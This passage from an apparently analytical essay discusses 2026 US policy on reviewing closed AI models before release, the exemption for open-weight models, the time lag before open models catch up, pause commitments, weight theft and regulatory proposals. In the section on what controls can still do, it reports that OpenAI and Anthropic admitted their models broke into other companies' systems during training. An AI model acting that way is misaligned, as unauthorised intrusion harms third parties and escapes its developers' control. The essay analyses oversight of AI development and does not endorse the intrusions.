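The 2025 rule did not restrict access through a developer's interface, whereas the 2026 controls cut off that access. Such controls are powerful against a closed model because the developer can switch it off for everyone. They would not have affected downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in mid-June while Anthropic's two models were unavailable.

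Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The direct delays were short compared with an open-weight lag of several months. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. The loss of trust may matter more, because a business that lost access to Fable 5 without warning has a good reason to build its next product on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

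### How much time a review gains

Suppose a company finishes a closed model on day 0. If the company released it that day, an open-weight model would match it on day 180. Instead, the government delays the release by 30 days and lets selected defenders use the model in the meantime.

| | Open-weight match | Time for defenders to prepare | Time between public release and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Day 180 | 180 days | 180 days |
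| 30-day review, followers depend on access to the closed model | Day 210 | 210 days | 180 days |
| 30-day review, followers work independently | Day 180 | 180 days | 150 days |

If followers need to train on the closed model's answers, or to see what it can do before they know what to build, the review delays them too and defenders gain the full 30 days. If followers work independently, defenders have no more time than they would after an immediate release, but they still benefit because criminals cannot try to get around the closed model's safeguards during the review.

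The truth is probably between these cases, because Chinese developers learn from American models but also do much of their own research. A 30-day review therefore probably delays a matching open-weight model by less than 30 days. That delay is useful to someone repairing a known software flaw, but it is very little time for rebuilding a hospital's computer systems.

### Why the framework left out open-weight models

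The White House showed the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption for open models the next day. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* [White House AI review excludes American open-weight models] (Xinhua, 2026) adds that companies were to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities for review. People familiar with the framework expected these to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An open-weight model might still face review later if its capabilities jumped.

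The "state of the art" standard changes over time, so an open-weight model that is always six months behind may never meet it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Mythos 5 only after closed developers had moved on to stronger models. A fixed standard, such as the ability to build working exploits for a modern browser, would still cover models with that ability as they became more common. The Diffusion Rule had a similar weakness, since both policies give a capability less weight as it spreads, even though more people can then misuse it.

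Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework is not supposed to restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that voluntary cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This is a reasonable defence of the framework, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has little reason to seek the US government's approval.

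Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese developers a boost the administration probably did not want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

Outsiders could not check most of these accounts because the White House did not publish the framework. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that month that it was still secret. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November,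 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy makes the exemption less useful even to the developers who benefit from it, because a company about to publish a strong open-weight model cannot tell what would count as a jump in capabilities or how the government would respond to one.

### Pauses and Anthropic's change of policy

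Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to make it safe, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

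Critics say Anthropic gave up a safety promise when keeping it became expensive. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A promise to pause only if everyone else does is also much easier to keep, because the condition may never be met.

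Anthropic's argument was about competitors in general, and its nearest competitors had closed models. When Anthropic changed the policy, OpenAI and Google were roughly level with it, while the best open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier. If Anthropic alone had paused, OpenAI and Google would have taken the lead long before the pause helped open-weight developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Open-weight models therefore cannot have been the main reason for the change, although they make the same problem harder to solve.

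If all the closed developers paused for six months, as the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed in 2023, and open-weight developers continued at their usual speed, the closed developers' lead would shrink by six months. With the lag of at least 26 months measured for GPT-3, they would still be at least 20 months ahead when the pause ended. With the 16-month lag measured for GPT-4, they would be 10 months ahead, and with a six-month lag they would have no lead left.

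This calculation probably exaggerates how fast the followers would catch up. During a pause they would have no new closed models to learn from, and they have much less compute. Matching a level someone else has reached is also easier than going past it. But anyone planning a pause today would have to assume that developers outside it would reach the frontier in only about six months.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce licensing unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. A short lag increases the number of capable developers, and several are now in China. A pause that includes the Chinese developers needs an agreement between governments, or at least strong evidence that each side would stop if the other did.

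### What controls on closed models can still do

The usual complaint is that these measures burden companies that already have safeguards but not the less careful companies that follow them. This is largely true of misuse, because a criminal who cannot get Fable 5 can download GLM-5.3. Restricting Fable 5 further would mainly deny it to honest customers.

The complaint is much weaker when the danger comes from the closed developers themselves. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. An open-weight model that arrives six months later does not undo that damage or make it less important to prevent. Such cases strengthen the argument for supervising the few companies with the most capable systems, but they also show a weakness in the August framework, whose tests take place shortly before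 release. The accidents happened earlier, during training, so a rule meant to prevent them would have to cover training and internal use.

Supervising closed developers also gives governments early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Officials can get this warning by testing a closed model and telling the right people, without holding the model back.

Restricting access to a model can also slow distillation, because competitors cannot collect answers from a model that only a few vetted partners can use. Once the model goes on sale, resellers can hide who is querying it, so the restriction mostly delays distillation rather than preventing it.

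Every measure that relies on holding a model back fails if somebody steals its weights. The thief gets the model's full capabilities at once, without the developer's safeguards and without waiting for an open-weight developer to catch up. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone else gets those capabilities too, as happened with the first LLaMA models in 2023.

A short lag reduces the value of stolen weights. By BIS's reasoning, they are valuable only until an equally good open-weight model is available, which now takes about six months from the closed model's release. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief, who also gains the months before its release. Security therefore deserves the most effort while a model is new or still secret. It is also easier to justify than licensing, because it protects the company's own property and doesn't restrict customers.

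### Proposals aimed at open-weight models

The most direct proposal is to test open-weight models before release, as governments already do with closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that developers who publish their weights should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also from Tech Policy Press, argues that reviews should consider how a company plans to release a model, along with its capabilities and any later training that changes them. A model whose safeguards users can remove needs a stricter test than the same model offered only through an interface.

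Congress would probably have to pass a law to make such a review compulsory in the United States. That law might be challenged under the First Amendment, since courts could treat publishing weights as a form of speech. If they did, the government would need clear standards, quick decisions and good evidence of harm.

The bigger problem is that a US review would directly cover only the weaker open-weight developers. If it stopped an American company from publishing a model no better than Kimi K3, the public would lose a useful model without becoming any safer.

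Anthropic has also published proposals for open-weight models, in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but the law firm warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. The firm wants rules based on capability and risk, and stresses that lawyers and security testers need open models to work with sensitive data.

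Governments can also restrict how people use Chinese models. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered putting developers on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign organisations, and other officials considered publicly warning against using the models.

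Liability would give hosts a strong reason to filter and monitor use of the models, or to stop offering them, but like other rules for hosts, it would do little against determined attackers. Putting a developer on the Entity List could cut it off from American suppliers and customers, but would not remove the copies of its models that people already have.

Much of the industry objected when some officials suggested restrictions in response to distillation. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control them after release. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. The argument about defenders is strong for a company that cannot get access to a programme like Glasswing, but weaker for a small hospital, which may have nobody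 able to run a model against its own systems before a criminal does.

An agreement with China could restrict the leading open-weight developers before they publish, which American law alone cannot do. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. But Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. There is some basis for cooperation, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds and Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. An agreement on shared tests and a minimum delay before release would require only a little more than these companies have already done voluntarily, while a ban on publishing strong models would make them give up the strategy that won them their users.

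Developers could also make the weights safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can still be useful without papers on dangerous viruses, while much of the knowledge needed to exploit software is also needed to write and repair it.

US policy has officially encouraged open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as strategically valuable and left developers to decide whether to publish them. This support has limits. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

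Promoting American open models could make the strongest open-weight models easier to regulate. If American rather than Chinese companies released those models, the US government could ask for the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss, or agree on a delay with the companies. Chinese companies could still publish their own models, but users would have less reason to choose them.
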